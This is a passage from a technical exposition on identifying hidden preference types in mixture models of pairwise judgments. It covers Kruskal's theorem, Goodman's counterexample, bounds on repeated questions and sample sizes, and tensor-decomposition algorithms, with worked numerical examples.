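After recovering a block's matrix, the analyst adds up entries to get the probabilities for each question. For example, a type's probability of choosing the first option on question 1 is the sum of its probabilities for "first, first" and "first, second". Since two of the blocks have full rank, Jennrich's argument is enough to prove this result. Kruskal's full theorem is useful when the blocks are more even in size or some types coincide on part of a block.

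The theorem is generic because some sets of types leave a block without full rank. Allman and colleagues use determinants to show that these cases have measure zero. A block has full rank if at least one of its r × r determinants is not zero, and each determinant is a polynomial in the types' answer probabilities. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere vanishes only on a set of measure zero, so a single example with a nonzero determinant is enough. With four types and a block of two questions, for example, each type could always give a different one of the four possible pairs of answers. The block's matrix would then be the identity, with determinant 1. The example does not have to be realistic, because it only has to show that the polynomial is not zero everywhere. Allman and colleagues use a different example, built from prime numbers, that works for blocks of any size.

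These determinants do not depend on the shares, as long as the shares are positive. The theorem therefore still holds if the analyst fixes the shares in advance, for example by assuming that all types are equally common.

An earlier result by Elmore, Hall and Neeman guaranteed identifiability for r types only when the number of questions grows like r·log2 r. The new bound grows like log2 r, and no bound can grow more slowly, because m yes/no questions produce only 2^m − 1 independent frequencies, against rm + r − 1 unknowns. The constant may still be improvable. The theorem requires nine questions for sixteen types, but seven already give as many frequencies as unknowns (127 of each).

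### Where counting misleads

The simplest failure occurs when two types differ on only two of the three questions. Suppose both types in the worked example had a mean of 0.4 on question 3. Then C13, C23 and the third central moment would all be zero, and the formula for τ_1 would reduce to zero divided by zero. The Kruskal ranks would be 2, 2 and 1, one short of the required total. Answers to question 3 would carry no information about the types, so the analyst would have only two useful judgments, and populations I, II and III would all be possible again. Adding a fourth question on which the types differ would fix this.

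Types that almost agree on a question are identifiable in theory but hard to estimate accurately in practice. In the original example, an error of 0.005 in C23 can move the estimate of τ_1 from 0.470 to as low as 0.455 or as high as 0.487. If the gap between the types on question 3 were a tenth as large, the same error could move the estimate to as low as 0.35 or as high as 0.72.

More surprisingly, identification can fail even when there are more independent frequencies than unknowns, as Goodman found in 1974 for three types and four yes/no questions. This case has 15 independent frequencies and 14 unknowns (twelve mean answers and two free shares), but the distributions that such populations can produce form a set of dimension 13. One degree of freedom in the parameters therefore has no effect on the data, and for almost every population, infinitely many others fit equally well.

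The following two populations are an example. In each of them, a type has the same mean answer on all four questions:

| Population | Shares | Mean answers of the three types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IV | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.6, 0, −0.6 |
| V | 0.192, 0.406, 0.402 | 0.7, 0.223, −0.559 |

The joint distribution of the four answers depends only on the population averages of the types' means and of the squares, cubes and fourth powers of those means. Both populations give 0, 0.24, 0 and 0.0864, apart from rounding. Because there are four averages but five unknowns (three means and two free shares), the unknowns can always change together in a way that leaves the averages the same. The same shortage arises when one question is repeated four times, since r types then need 2r − 1 answers per person, or five for three types. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*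 (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) traces this bound to Teicher in 1963.

The same trouble arises when a type's answer probabilities differ from question to question. On a yes/no question, each type's row has two entries, and an invertible 2 × 2 matrix can turn any three different rows into any other three, up to scale. Applying a suitable matrix to each question therefore makes any four questions that separate all three types look like one question repeated four times. One can then move along the free direction and undo the transformations. If no probability is exactly 0 or 1, small moves lead to other valid populations.

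The missing dimension also shows up as extra equations that the frequencies must satisfy. If the four questions are split into two pairs and the frequencies written as a 4 × 4 table, the table has rank at most 3 when there are three types, so its determinant is zero. There are three ways to form the pairs, and two of the resulting equations are independent, which reduces 15 dimensions to 13. *On the ideals of Secant Varieties to certain rational varieties* uses such rearrangements to explain Goodman's case and a larger family like it. Fienberg, Rinaldo and colleagues (2007) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data* that a test of whether three types fit a real table must therefore use more degrees of freedom, here two instead of one.

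Catalisano, Geramita and Gimigliano (2008), in *Secant Varieties of P^1 × ... × P^1 (n-times) Are Not Defective*, prove that for yes/no questions, every combination of r and m except Goodman's has the dimension expected from counting unknowns and frequencies. In those cases, if the unknowns do not outnumber the frequencies, only finitely many populations generically fit the data. There may still be more than one, even after relabelling, and Allman and colleagues warn that counting dimensions cannot rule this out. For example, five types and five questions give 29 unknowns and 31 frequencies, but for five types the theorem guarantees a unique answer only with seven or more questions.

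### What changes for Bradley–Terry types

Allman and colleagues let the mean answers of each type take any values between −1 and +1. The mean answers of Bradley–Terry types may be more constrained, depending on which pairs people compare.

If the compared pairs form no cycle, there is no restriction on a type's mean answers. Suppose the questions are "A or B", "B or C" and "C or D". A mean answer P between items i and j corresponds to the weight ratio w_i/w_j = (1 + P)/(1 − P). We can set A's weight to 1, choose any mean answer to "A or B" and calculate B's weight, then continue to C and D in the same way. Every profile of mean answers is therefore possible, so the generic result still applies, and the recovered profiles give the weights directly. A chain of four items provides the three questions that two types need. Three or four types need a chain of six items, and five to eight types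 need a chain of eight. Pairs that share no items also work, but they reveal only the ratio of weights within each pair.

A cycle takes away some of this freedom. In the summaries example, the answers to "A or B" and "B or C" determine the third one:

P_AC = (P_AB + P_BC)/(1 + P_AB·P_BC).

When both known answers are 1/3, this gives 3/5, which matches the brevity type's profile. The possible profiles now form a surface inside a cube. A surface has no volume, so a theorem that allows exceptions of measure zero could in principle fail at every point on it.

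Such failures occur in related models. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2010), in *Parameter identifiability in a class of random graph mixture models*, study networks whose members belong to hidden groups. Their general theorem requires the probability of a connection to differ for every combination of groups, so the popular special case with one probability within groups and another between them needed separate proofs. Gu and Dunson (2021), in *Bayesian Pyramids*, require some classes to share answer probabilities, and had to prove an additional algebraic result before applying Kruskal's theorem.

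Bradley–Terry types provide an example of their own. Put "A or B", "B or C" and "A or C" in the same block. Two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both have probability

w_A w_B w_C / ((w_A + w_B)(w_B + w_C)(w_A + w_C)),

which is 4/45 for the brevity type. Two columns of the block's matrix are therefore always equal, and its rank cannot exceed 7. With eight unrestricted types, a block of three questions would generically have rank 8. Here the Kruskal ranks sum to at most 7 + 8 + 2 = 17, one less than the theorem requires. This does not prove that the eight types are unidentifiable, because another way of forming the blocks might work. It does show that the generic result cannot simply be copied over. The equality also offers a check on the model. Since the two circular patterns are equally likely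 within every type, they should be equally common in the whole population.

Where cycles exist, the analyst has to check the rank condition for the profiles that Bradley–Terry types can have. Finding one choice of weights that satisfies the condition is again enough. The answer probabilities are ratios of polynomials in the weights, with denominators that are never zero, so each determinant is also such a ratio. If a determinant is nonzero for one choice of weights, it is nonzero for almost all of them. Allman and colleagues used the same step in 2009 for hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes over time and the block matrices are likewise restricted.

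A cycle of questions can cause a problem only if it lies within a single block, so often no calculation is necessary. With four items, for example, the blocks could be {A or B, C or D}, {A or C, B or D} and {A or D}. The five questions contain several cycles, but neither of the two larger blocks contains one. Within each block, a Bradley–Terry type can have any mean answers, so each larger block has full rank except on a set of weights of measure zero. The types also differ on "A or D" except on a set of measure zero, so all three conditions hold together for almost all weights. Five linked judgments about four items are therefore generically enough to identify up to four Bradley–Terry types and their shares.

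## How many judgments per person and how many people are needed

How many judgments each person must give depends on whether they answer one question repeatedly or several different questions. To identify r types, an analyst needs 2r − 1 answers per person to the same yes/no question, whereas one answer to each of 2⌈log2 r⌉ + 1 different questions is generically enough. The number of people needed depends mainly on how much the types differ. A couple of thousand people may be enough to recover two very different types, while some populations of five types require millions.

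### Repeating one question

Write p for a person's probability of choosing the first option. It equals (1 + P)/2, where P is the person's mean answer. If everyone answers the same question m times, the order of a person's answers carries no information, so the analyst only needs to count how often each person chose the first option. The proportion of people who chose it j times is

C(m, j) · E[p^j (1 − p)^(m−j)],

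where C(m, j) is the number of ways to pick j of the m answers and E is the average over the population. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only the averages of p, p², …, p^m. These are the first m moments of p, and m repeats reveal nothing else, however many people take part.

Two repeats cannot identify two types. Consider these populations:

| Population | Types' values of p | Shares | E[p] | E[p²] | E[p³] |
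| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VI | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.260 |
| VII | 0.1, 0.725 | 0.36, 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.244 |

In both, 34 percent of people choose the first option twice, 34 percent never choose it and 32 percent choose it once. A third repeat separates them:

| First option chosen | Three times | Twice | Once | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population VI | 26.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
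| Population VII | 24.4% | 28.7% | 19.3% | 27.6% |

About 530 people answering three times each are enough to decide between the two populations with a 5 percent chance of error, by the usual normal approximation.

The third repeat also lets the analyst calculate the types directly, by a method that Prony devised two centuries ago. Look for a polynomial p² + bp + c that is zero at both types' values of p. Its average over the population must then be zero, and so must the average of p times the polynomial. In population VI, this gives

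0.34 + 0.5b + c = 0 and 0.26 + 0.34b + 0.5c = 0.

The solution is b = −1 and c = 0.16, and the roots of p² − p + 0.16 are 0.2 and 0.8. For r types, the polynomial has r unknown coefficients, so the method needs r equations. The last equation uses the moment of order 2r − 1.

*Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* (Rabani, Schulman and Swamy, 2012) showed that 2r − 1 is the smallest number of judgments per person that is enough to recover any set of r types when there are finitely many possible answers. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) extended the result to answers of any kind, including continuous ratings.

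For yes/no questions, the proof is short. Suppose two populations with r types each have the same first 2r − 1 moments. Together they contain at most 2r different values of p. At each value, subtract the second population's share from the first's. The differences c_i satisfy

Σ_i c_i p_i^l = 0 for l = 0, 1, …, 2r − 1.

There are at least as many of these linear equations as unknowns. Because the values p_i all differ, the only solution is that every c_i is zero, so the populations are identical.

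With only 2r − 2 repeats, there is one fewer equation, so a nonzero solution exists for any 2r values of p. Its ith term is proportional to 1/Π_{j≠i}(p_i − p_j), which changes sign from each value of p to the next. The positive terms give the shares of one population and the negative terms those of another, so the two populations' types alternate along the scale. Populations VI and VII were built by applying this method to the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.725 and 0.8.

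"Identifiable" here means that no other population with r or fewer types fits the data. Ruling out populations with more types takes one more repeat, or 2r in all, as Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher note. For yes/no questions, 2r repeats are enough because the square of Prony's polynomial has degree 2r, so they determine its average, which is zero. Since a square is never negative, an average of zero means that everyone's p is one of the polynomial's r roots.

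### Several answers and different questions

Kruskal's theorem explains why repeating one question is less efficient than asking different ones. With the m judgments split into three blocks, the theorem requires the blocks' Kruskal ranks to sum to at least 2r + 2, where r is the number of types. A block of b repeats has only b + 1 distinguishable results, because only the count matters, so its rank is at most b + 1. The three ranks then sum to at most m + 3, so at least 2r − 1 repeats are needed. When the questions differ, each extra one can double a block's rank. For eight types, the condition requires 15 repeats of one question but only seven different questions.

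Questions with more than two possible answers fall in between. Suppose that the answer distributions of any k types are linearly independent. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher prove that a block of b repeats then has Kruskal rank at least b(k − 1) + 1, or r if that is smaller. It follows that r types are identifiable when

m ≥ (2r − 1)/(k − 1).

For a yes/no question, k is 2 and the bound is again 2r − 1. With three options, k can be 3, in which case five types need five repeats instead of nine. If all r types are linearly independent, three repeats are enough for any r. The bound is sharp because, for any m below it, some set of types with the same k is not identifiable.

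The result also covers short questionnaires that people complete more than once. Two yes/no questions have four possible pairs of answers, and generically any four types have linearly independent distributions over those pairs. With k = 4, three rounds are enough to identify five types, using six judgments per person instead of nine, provided people answer afresh each time.

The logarithmic count for different questions is consistent with this. Repeating a question is the special case in which each type has the same answer probability on every question. Generic identifiability ignores such cases because they have measure zero among all possible types, but a survey that repeats a question always produces one.

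A guarantee without exceptions is also possible with different questions, but it requires as many questions as it would repeats. *Source Identification for Mixtures of Product Distributions* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2020) shows that r types are identifiable if there are 2r − 1 questions on each of which no two types have the same answer probability. The method uses 2r − 2 of these questions to calculate the higher moments of p on the remaining one, which a survey could otherwise obtain only by repeating that question. The simplest case is the formula C12·C13/C23 for two types, which gives the persistent disagreement on question 1 without repeating it.

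Ritchie and colleagues call the 2r − 1 bound "probably pessimistic" in practice. This is reasonable for varied questionnaires, where few types will coincide as the worst case requires. It is less reassuring for a study that repeats a single yes/no question, because the bound then applies to almost every population.

### How many people two types take

If there are two types and N people from population I each answer its three different questions, direct calculation gives a standard error of about 2.16/√N for the estimated share of type 1. With a thousand people, the standard error is 0.07. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,860 people, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 11,600.

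Most of this requirement comes from having to learn the profiles along with the share. If the analyst already knew the profiles, answers to question 1 alone would give the share with a standard error of 0.69/√N, and 190 people would be enough to bring that error down to 0.05.

The number of people needed rises steeply as the types become more alike. If the gap between the types on each question is half as large, while the population means and the shares stay the same, a standard error of 0.05 requires about 130,000 people, 70 times as many as before. The estimate of the share relies on the third central moment, which contains the product of all three gaps. Halving the gaps makes this moment eight times smaller but hardly changes the noise in individual answers. Since the standard error falls only with the square root of N, the analyst needs at least 64 times as many people.

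Rare types also need more data to recover. The same moment contains the factor q_1 q_2 (q_2 − q_1), and the covariances contain q_1 q_2, so both shrink towards zero as one type becomes rare.

### Why the number of people can grow exponentially

With more types, some populations become very hard to tell apart even when the types within each one differ a lot. The alternating recipe shows how this happens. Place 2r values of p at equal distances from 0 to 1 and assign them alternately to two populations. The shares are then proportional to binomial coefficients. For r = 3, they are:

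| Population | Types' values of p | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VIII | 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 1/16, 10/16, 5/16 |
| IX | 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 5/16, 10/16, 1/16 |

These populations have the same first four moments, so four repeats cannot distinguish them. A fifth repeat can, but the proportion of people who choose the first option all five times differs between them by only 0.24 percentage points.

In general, the two populations agree on every moment up to order 2r − 2. With m = 2r − 1 repeats, the largest difference in the probability of any set of results is m!/m^m, which shrinks exponentially as r grows. The last column of the next table gives the approximate number of people needed to decide between the two populations with a 5 percent chance of error:

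| Types | Repeats | Gap between neighbouring types | Largest difference in probability | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 22% | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 3.8% | 1,500 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.61% | 61,000 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.094% | 2.6 million |

Each additional type multiplies the number of people needed by roughly 40. The types in these populations are nearly as far apart as they can be on one question, because any r values between 0 and 1 include two that are at most 1/(r − 1) apart.

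Rabani and colleagues use the same alternating arrangement on a shorter stretch of the scale. They measure error by transport distance, the average distance people's values of p would have to move to turn one population into the other. They prove that with 2r − 2 repeats, even infinitely many people cannot guarantee an error below 1/(8r), although the types are at least 1/(2r) apart. They also prove that when the number of repeats is any fixed multiple of 2r − 1, some sets of types with a separation of order 1/r can be recovered to within a quarter of that separation only with a number of people exponential in r.

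Much longer surveys avoid the need for exponentially many people because they collect enough answers to classify each person individually. Rabani and colleagues observe that with about r² log r repeats, on the order of r³ people are enough. Each person's frequency of choosing the first option is then accurate enough to show their type, so the analyst can sort people into groups. Types so rare that nobody in the sample belongs to them hardly affect the transport distance.

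### Bounds that depend on separation

The hard cases above repeat one question. For different questions, the strongest general results depend on the separation ζ, the smallest difference between any two types' probabilities of choosing the first option on the same question. Gordon, Jahn and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions*, prove that if 2r − 1 questions all have separation at least ζ, one can estimate every share and answer probability to within ε from

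(1/ζ)^O(r) · (1/q_min)^O(1) · (1/ε)²

people, where q_min is the smallest share. O(r) stands for an exponent that grows at most in proportion to r, so the formula describes how the requirement grows, but it does not give a number for a particular survey. The 2020 method needed an exponent of order r² log r with 3r − 3 questions, and of order r³ with 2r − 1.

The improvement comes from a better bound on how close a block of questions can come to losing its full rank. Take r − 1 questions and form the matrix of all products of each type's answer probabilities on them. Its smallest singular value measures how nearly its columns, one for each type, are linearly dependent. Gordon and colleagues show that this value exceeds

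(1/√r) · (ζ/(2√5))^(r−1).

Sampling errors therefore cannot grow by more than a factor of order (1/ζ)^O(r) when the analyst works back from the answers to the types.

They also prove that this is close to the best possible. When ζ is at most 1/(8r), some populations require at least (1/(rζ))^Ω(r) · (1/ε) people, where the exponent Ω(r) grows at least in proportion to r. If ζ shrinks faster than 1/r by some fixed power of r, and q_min is not too small, the upper and lower bounds have exponents of the same order. When the separation ζ is near its largest possible value, a gap remains between the upper bound of exp(O(r log r)) and the lower bound of exp(Ω(r)).

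The proof of the lower bound changes only the shares. Suppose a single repeated question has three types, with p equal to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and each type has a share of one third. Now move ten percentage points from the middle type to the outer two, five to each. The mean of p stays the same and its second moment rises by only 0.001. Even if the analyst knew all three values of p, it would take nearly 80,000 people, each answering five times, to tell whether the shares had changed (again with a 5 percent chance of error). If the values were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, about 570 people would be enough.

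This kind of failure does not matter for every purpose, because the two sets of shares are hard to distinguish only because they predict almost the same answers. Computer scientists therefore separate "learning" a mixture, which means finding any model that reproduces the distribution of answers, from identifying its types. Learning the mixture may be enough to forecast answers to the same questions, but a claim that a third of the population belongs to a middle group requires identifying the types.

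Adding questions that don't separate the types does little harm statistically. If a long questionnaire contains 2r − 1 well-separated questions, the number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of its length, even if the analyst doesn't know which questions they are. But finding them can take a very long time, because Gordon and colleagues' algorithm then tries every possible subset.

### When a polynomial number of people is enough

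The exponential lower bounds all rely on blocks that are very close to losing full rank. If the types' answer profiles are instead clearly linearly independent, the number of people needed can grow as a power of r. Oh and Shah's upper bound for mixed multinomial logit models is of this kind. It requires that the profiles differ substantially and that no single comparison account for too much of the difference between them.

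Types can differ without being linearly independent, as when one type's answer probabilities are the average of two others'. Rabani and colleagues point out that methods that assume independence fail on such populations. Their own method works on them, but the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with r.

Not everyone has to answer many times, though. Suppose each answer is a choice among n items and there are r types. To learn each type's choice probabilities to within a total error of ε, the method needs three samples of people. In two of them, people answer once or twice, and the sample sizes are roughly proportional to n. In the third, people answer 2r − 1 times, and the sample size is (r/ε)^O(r²), which does not depend on n. With a few types and thousands of items, most participants would need to answer only once or twice.

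For varied yes/no questions, the typical case may be much easier than the worst one. Gordon and colleagues remark that their algorithm works for types in general position with only about 2 log2 r + 1 questions, and that the number of people it needs is exponential in the number of questions it uses. An exponential of a logarithm is a power of r, so the number of people could grow polynomially in r. They suggest this possibility but don't prove it. One reason for optimism is that earlier researchers proved a similar improvement for tensor decomposition after adding a little random noise to the components.

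Outside knowledge about who belongs to which type can also reduce the number of people needed. Sood and Shah (2026), in *Learning Mixtures of Exponential Family*, study two types when the analyst can limit the possible assignments of people to types in advance. Their error bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of possible assignments. For example, everyone before some unknown point in a dataset might belong to one type and everyone after it to the other, as could happen if a company changed its supplier of annotators. With N people, there are then only about N possible assignments, and the number of people required is polynomial in the number of questions. The method also allows a person's answers to depend on each other, as long as the pattern of dependence is the same for both types. It does not cover the usual case in which each person's type is drawn independently, because there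 are then 2^N possible assignments.

### Rankings and choices from larger menus

Asking people to compare more items at a time can replace linked judgments, but not always. The two populations that rank a and b above c and d are the standard counterexample, since no comparison of three items can tell them apart. Oh and Shah cite a more general result by Ammar, Oh, Shah and Voloch (2014). For n items and up to n/2 types, comparisons of log n items at a time cannot distinguish some mixtures from each other.

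Extending the four-item example to b pairs of items shows why. Everyone ranks the first pair above the second, the second above the third, and so on, so people differ only in which item of each pair they put first. In one population, everyone reverses an even number of pairs, and in the other, everyone reverses an odd number. Within each population, all the permitted patterns are equally common. A comparison that leaves out even one of the 2b items misses the order of at least one pair, and the remaining orders have the same distribution in both populations. Each population has 2^(b−1) types, which is half the number of items if everyone ranks enough further items identically at the bottom to bring the total to 2^b.

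Linked judgments can distinguish the two populations, but only if each person gives enough of them. Suppose the usual order of each pair is coded as +1 and the reversed order as −1. If the same person judges all b pairs, the product of the answers is always +1 in the first population and −1 in the second. Any b − 1 linked judgments about the pairs have the same distribution in both populations. With eight items and four types, three linked judgments from one person are enough to tell the populations apart, while two linked judgments, or comparisons of five items at a time, provide no information about the difference.

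The people in these examples never deviate from a ranking. Ordinary logit types, with positive weights, are easier to identify. Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, reports an earlier theorem by Chierichetti and colleagues for any two types with equal shares and at least three items. If the analyst knows how often people choose each item from every menu of two or three, the types are identifiable, even though each person makes only one choice.

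Asking readers to choose among three summaries can distinguish divided preferences from indifference when pairs can't. If half of readers like brevity and half like detail, every pair of summaries splits 50/50, as it would if all readers were indifferent. But when readers choose among all three at once, 28.6 percent choose the medium summary and 35.7 percent choose each of the others, whereas indifferent readers would choose each a third of the time.

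The theorem and the four-item example are compatible because a strict ranking is the limit of logit types whose weights grow more unequal. Suppose each person gives their favourite in each pair four times the weight of the other item, and gives the upper pair 1,000 times the weight of the lower one. The proportion of people who choose c over a is then 0.10 percent in one population and 0.21 percent in the other. Detecting that difference would take thousands of anonymous answers to this question. But if answers are coded as +1 or −1, the average product of one person's answers to "a or b" and "c or d" is 0.36 in one population and −0.36 in the other, so two linked judgments from each of about 20 people would be enough to tell the populations apart.

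Types are harder to recover when their shares are unequal. Tang notes that with three items, some pairs of types cannot be identified from choices, even if the analyst knows the shares, but proves that such exceptions have measure zero for any number of items from three up. When the shares are known, Tang's algorithm needs on the order of n³/ε² choices, made from menus of all n items or all but one, to estimate the weights to within a relative error of ε. The guarantee assumes that no item is overwhelmingly popular or unpopular, and that every pair of types is identifiable for some fixed number of items. Tang conjectured that this holds for four items.

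### Recovering a distribution without assuming types

If opinions vary continuously, there may be no small number of types to find, but the analyst can still ask how p is distributed across the population. The naive approach is to estimate each person's p as the fraction of times they chose the first option, then plot the estimates. With few answers per person, this exaggerates disagreement. If everyone has p = 0.5 and answers five times, the estimates are off by 0.19 on average.

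Tian and colleagues estimate the moments of p instead. If a person chooses the first option X times out of m, the ratio C(X, k)/C(m, k) is an unbiased estimate of that person's p^k. Averaging this ratio over people estimates the kth moment, for each k up to m. A linear program then finds a distribution on a fine grid whose moments match the estimates as closely as possible.

With high probability, the transport distance between the estimate and the truth is at most

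π/m + O(3^m · m ln m / √N).

For large N, the error therefore falls as 1/m, whereas the naive estimate's error falls only as 1/√m. No method can do better than order 1/m, because for every m there is a distribution on which its average error exceeds 1/(4m), however many people answer. Populations VIII and IX, for example, agree on four moments but are 0.2 apart in transport distance, so no estimate from four repeats can be closer than 0.1 to both.

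The upper bound is not informative for very short surveys. With five answers, π/m is 0.63, and the largest possible distance between two distributions on this scale is 1. Tian and colleagues' tests on synthetic and real data gave better results than the theorem guarantees.

The second term matters more for planning. Its factor of 3^m means that N must grow at least as fast as 9^m for the theorem to guarantee an error of order 1/m. Extra repeats are therefore guaranteed to help at this rate only while m is below some multiple of log N. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* establishes the same rate in that range for a more familiar method, which chooses the distribution of p that makes the observed answers most likely. That method is also efficient to compute.

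Tian and colleagues extend their result to several questions, each repeated m times. They then estimate the joint distribution of people's answer probabilities, which shows, for example, whether people who reliably prefer short summaries also reliably prefer plain language. The error still falls as 1/m when the number of people, N, is large enough, but the N required grows quickly with the number of questions.

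## Recovering the types from moments by tensor decomposition

Even when three linked judgments identify the types, an analyst has to compute them from incomplete and noisy answers. Oh and Shah's algorithm first estimates each type's share and answer profile from the second and third moments, then converts each profile into Bradley–Terry weights.

### Moments from incomplete questionnaires

There are n items and a fixed pool of K pairs of items. Each person answers m questions drawn at random from the pool. The analyst records a person's answers as a list of K numbers, with +1 or −1 for each answered question and 0 for each unanswered one.

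The average of x_k x_l over all people is too small, because the product is zero for anyone who skipped either question. A person answers both with probability m(m − 1)/(K(K − 1)), so dividing by this probability corrects the average. For three questions, the probability is m(m − 1)(m − 2)/(K(K − 1)(K − 2)). This is zero when m = 2, because nobody answers three questions, so the method needs at least three judgments per person.

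The corrected averages estimate the entries of

M2 = Σ_a q_a P_a P_aᵀ and M3 = Σ_a q_a P_a ⊗ P_a ⊗ P_a,

where P_a is the profile of type a and ⊗ means that each entry of the tensor is a product of three profile entries. Consider a pool of six questions and two types:

| | Share | Mean answer, questions 1–3 | Mean answer, questions 4–6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Type 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

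If everyone answers three questions, a fifth of people answer any given pair and a twentieth answer any given triple. The second moment is 0.16 for two questions in the same group and −0.128 for two in different groups.

### Filling in the diagonal

The data cannot supply the diagonal of M2, because nobody answers the same question twice. Squaring a single answer does not help, because the result is always 1, whatever the types are.

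The missing entries follow from the rank of M2, which is at most r. With two types, every 3 × 3 determinant taken from M2 is therefore zero. Call the missing first entry d, and take rows 1, 2 and 4 and columns 1, 3 and 5:

| | Question 1 | Question 3 | Question 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | d | 0.16 | −0.128 |
| Question 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.128 |
| Question 4 | −0.128 | −0.128 | 0.16 |

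The determinant is 0.0092(d − 0.16), so d = 0.16. The same calculation works for r types if the pool has at least 2r + 1 questions and the submatrices involved are invertible.

With noisy data, it is better to use all the entries at once. Jain and Oh (2013), in *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions*, do this by alternating minimization. They write M2 as a product UVᵀ, where U and V each have K rows and r columns. The procedure starts from the leading r eigenvectors of M2 with its diagonal set to zero. It then alternates between the factors, holding one fixed while fitting the other to the off-diagonal entries by least squares. The product of the final factors supplies the missing diagonal. Jain and Oh prove that, under conditions on M2, the procedure converges to the true matrix if the off-diagonal entries are exact, and that small errors in those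 entries cause a limited error in the result. Their analysis assumed that each person answers every question, and Oh and Shah extended it to the case where each person answers a random few.

M3 is missing the entries where at least two of its three indices are equal, which is 96 of 216 entries in the example. The algorithm doesn't fill them in, because a much smaller tensor is enough.

### Why whitening makes the types orthogonal

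Let B be the matrix whose columns are √q_a P_a, so that M2 = BBᵀ. The second moment determines B only up to a rotation. Whitening changes coordinates so that only this rotation remains to be found.

Write M2 = UDUᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix of its r nonzero eigenvalues and the columns of U are the eigenvectors. Let W = UD^(−1/2). Then

(WᵀB)(WᵀB)ᵀ = WᵀM2W = I.

Since WᵀB is an r × r matrix, its columns must be perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Call them v_a = √q_a WᵀP_a. Applying W to all three indices of M3 gives an r × r × r tensor,

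H = Σ_a q_a (WᵀP_a) ⊗ (WᵀP_a) ⊗ (WᵀP_a) = Σ_a (1/√q_a) v_a ⊗ v_a ⊗ v_a.

The types are now orthogonal directions, each with a coefficient that depends only on its share.

Each entry of M3 is a known linear combination of the entries of H, so the analyst can estimate H by least squares from the triples that people answered. In the example, H has four distinct entries, which the analyst estimates from 20 triples of questions. The analyst estimates the second moment from half the respondents and the third from the other half, which keeps the two sets of errors independent and simplifies the proof.

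The example's nonzero eigenvalues are 0.864 and 0.096, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1)/√6 and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√6. The original profiles are 143 degrees apart, and whitening maps them to v_1 = (0.707, 0.707) and v_2 = (−0.707, 0.707), which are at right angles. The small tensor has H_111 = H_122 = −0.395 and H_112 = H_222 = 1.186.

### Power iteration

Oh and Shah find the directions with the tensor power method, which *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) analyses. The method starts with any vector θ of length 1, replaces it with the vector whose ith entry is Σ_jl H_ijl θ_j θ_l, and rescales the result to length 1.

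Suppose θ = Σ_a c_a v_a, and let λ_a = 1/√q_a. Because the v_a are orthonormal, one step before rescaling turns θ into Σ_a λ_a c_a² v_a. Multiplying each new coefficient by λ_a gives (λ_a c_a)², so each step squares the ratio of λ_a c_a between any two types, and the type that starts with the largest |λ_a c_a| soon dominates.

Starting from θ = (1, 0), the first step simply reads off H_111 and H_211, giving (−0.395, 1.186). This vector has length 1.25, so rescaling gives (−0.316, 0.949). Further steps converge quickly:

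| Step | θ | Size of λ_2 c_2 relative to λ_1 c_1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 1 | (−0.316, 0.949) | 4 |
| 2 | (−0.614, 0.789) | 16 |
| 3 | (−0.702, 0.713) | 256 |
| 4 | (−0.707, 0.707) | 65,536 |

The limit is v_2. Its coefficient, Σ_ijl H_ijl θ_i θ_j θ_l, is 2.236, so type 2's share is 1/2.236² = 0.2. Undoing the whitening gives its profile, λ_2 UD^(1/2) v_2, whose entries are −0.4 for the first three questions and 0.8 for the others. Subtracting 2.236 v_2 ⊗ v_2 ⊗ v_2 from H leaves only type 1, and the same steps give its share, 0.8, and its profile.

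Ordinary power iteration on a matrix converges to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue from almost every starting point. In the tensor version, each type attracts some of the starting points. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that the points leading to none of the types, such as those where the two largest values of |λ_a c_a| are exactly equal, have measure zero. The tensor version also works when types have equal shares, but a faster method that flattens H into a matrix and computes its singular vectors fails in that case.

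A tensor estimated from data usually has no exact orthogonal decomposition, so the robust version of the method tries many random starting points, keeps the one that ends with the largest coefficient, runs more steps from there, and subtracts the result before looking for the next type. It tends to find the rarest type first, because λ_a = 1/√q_a is largest for that type. If the error in H has size ε, with ε below a constant times the smallest λ divided by r, then with high probability each v_a is accurate to within 8ε/λ_a and each λ_a to within 5ε. Errors don't accumulate over repeated subtractions. Anandkumar and colleagues report that earlier methods based on simultaneous diagonalization, the idea behind Jennrich's argument, amplify errors in both theory and practice by a factor that grows with r.

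Whitening can amplify errors too. In the example, it divides by the square root of the smaller eigenvalue up to three times, which multiplies noise by as much as 34. Even if the whitening matrix is exact, the estimate of H_222 has a standard error of about 552/√N when each of N people answers three questions. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 30 million people. If everyone answered all six questions, each person would supply 20 triples instead of one, and about 1.1 million people would be enough. The people in this example have fairly weak preferences, which makes the third moment small compared with the noise.

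### From answer profiles to item weights

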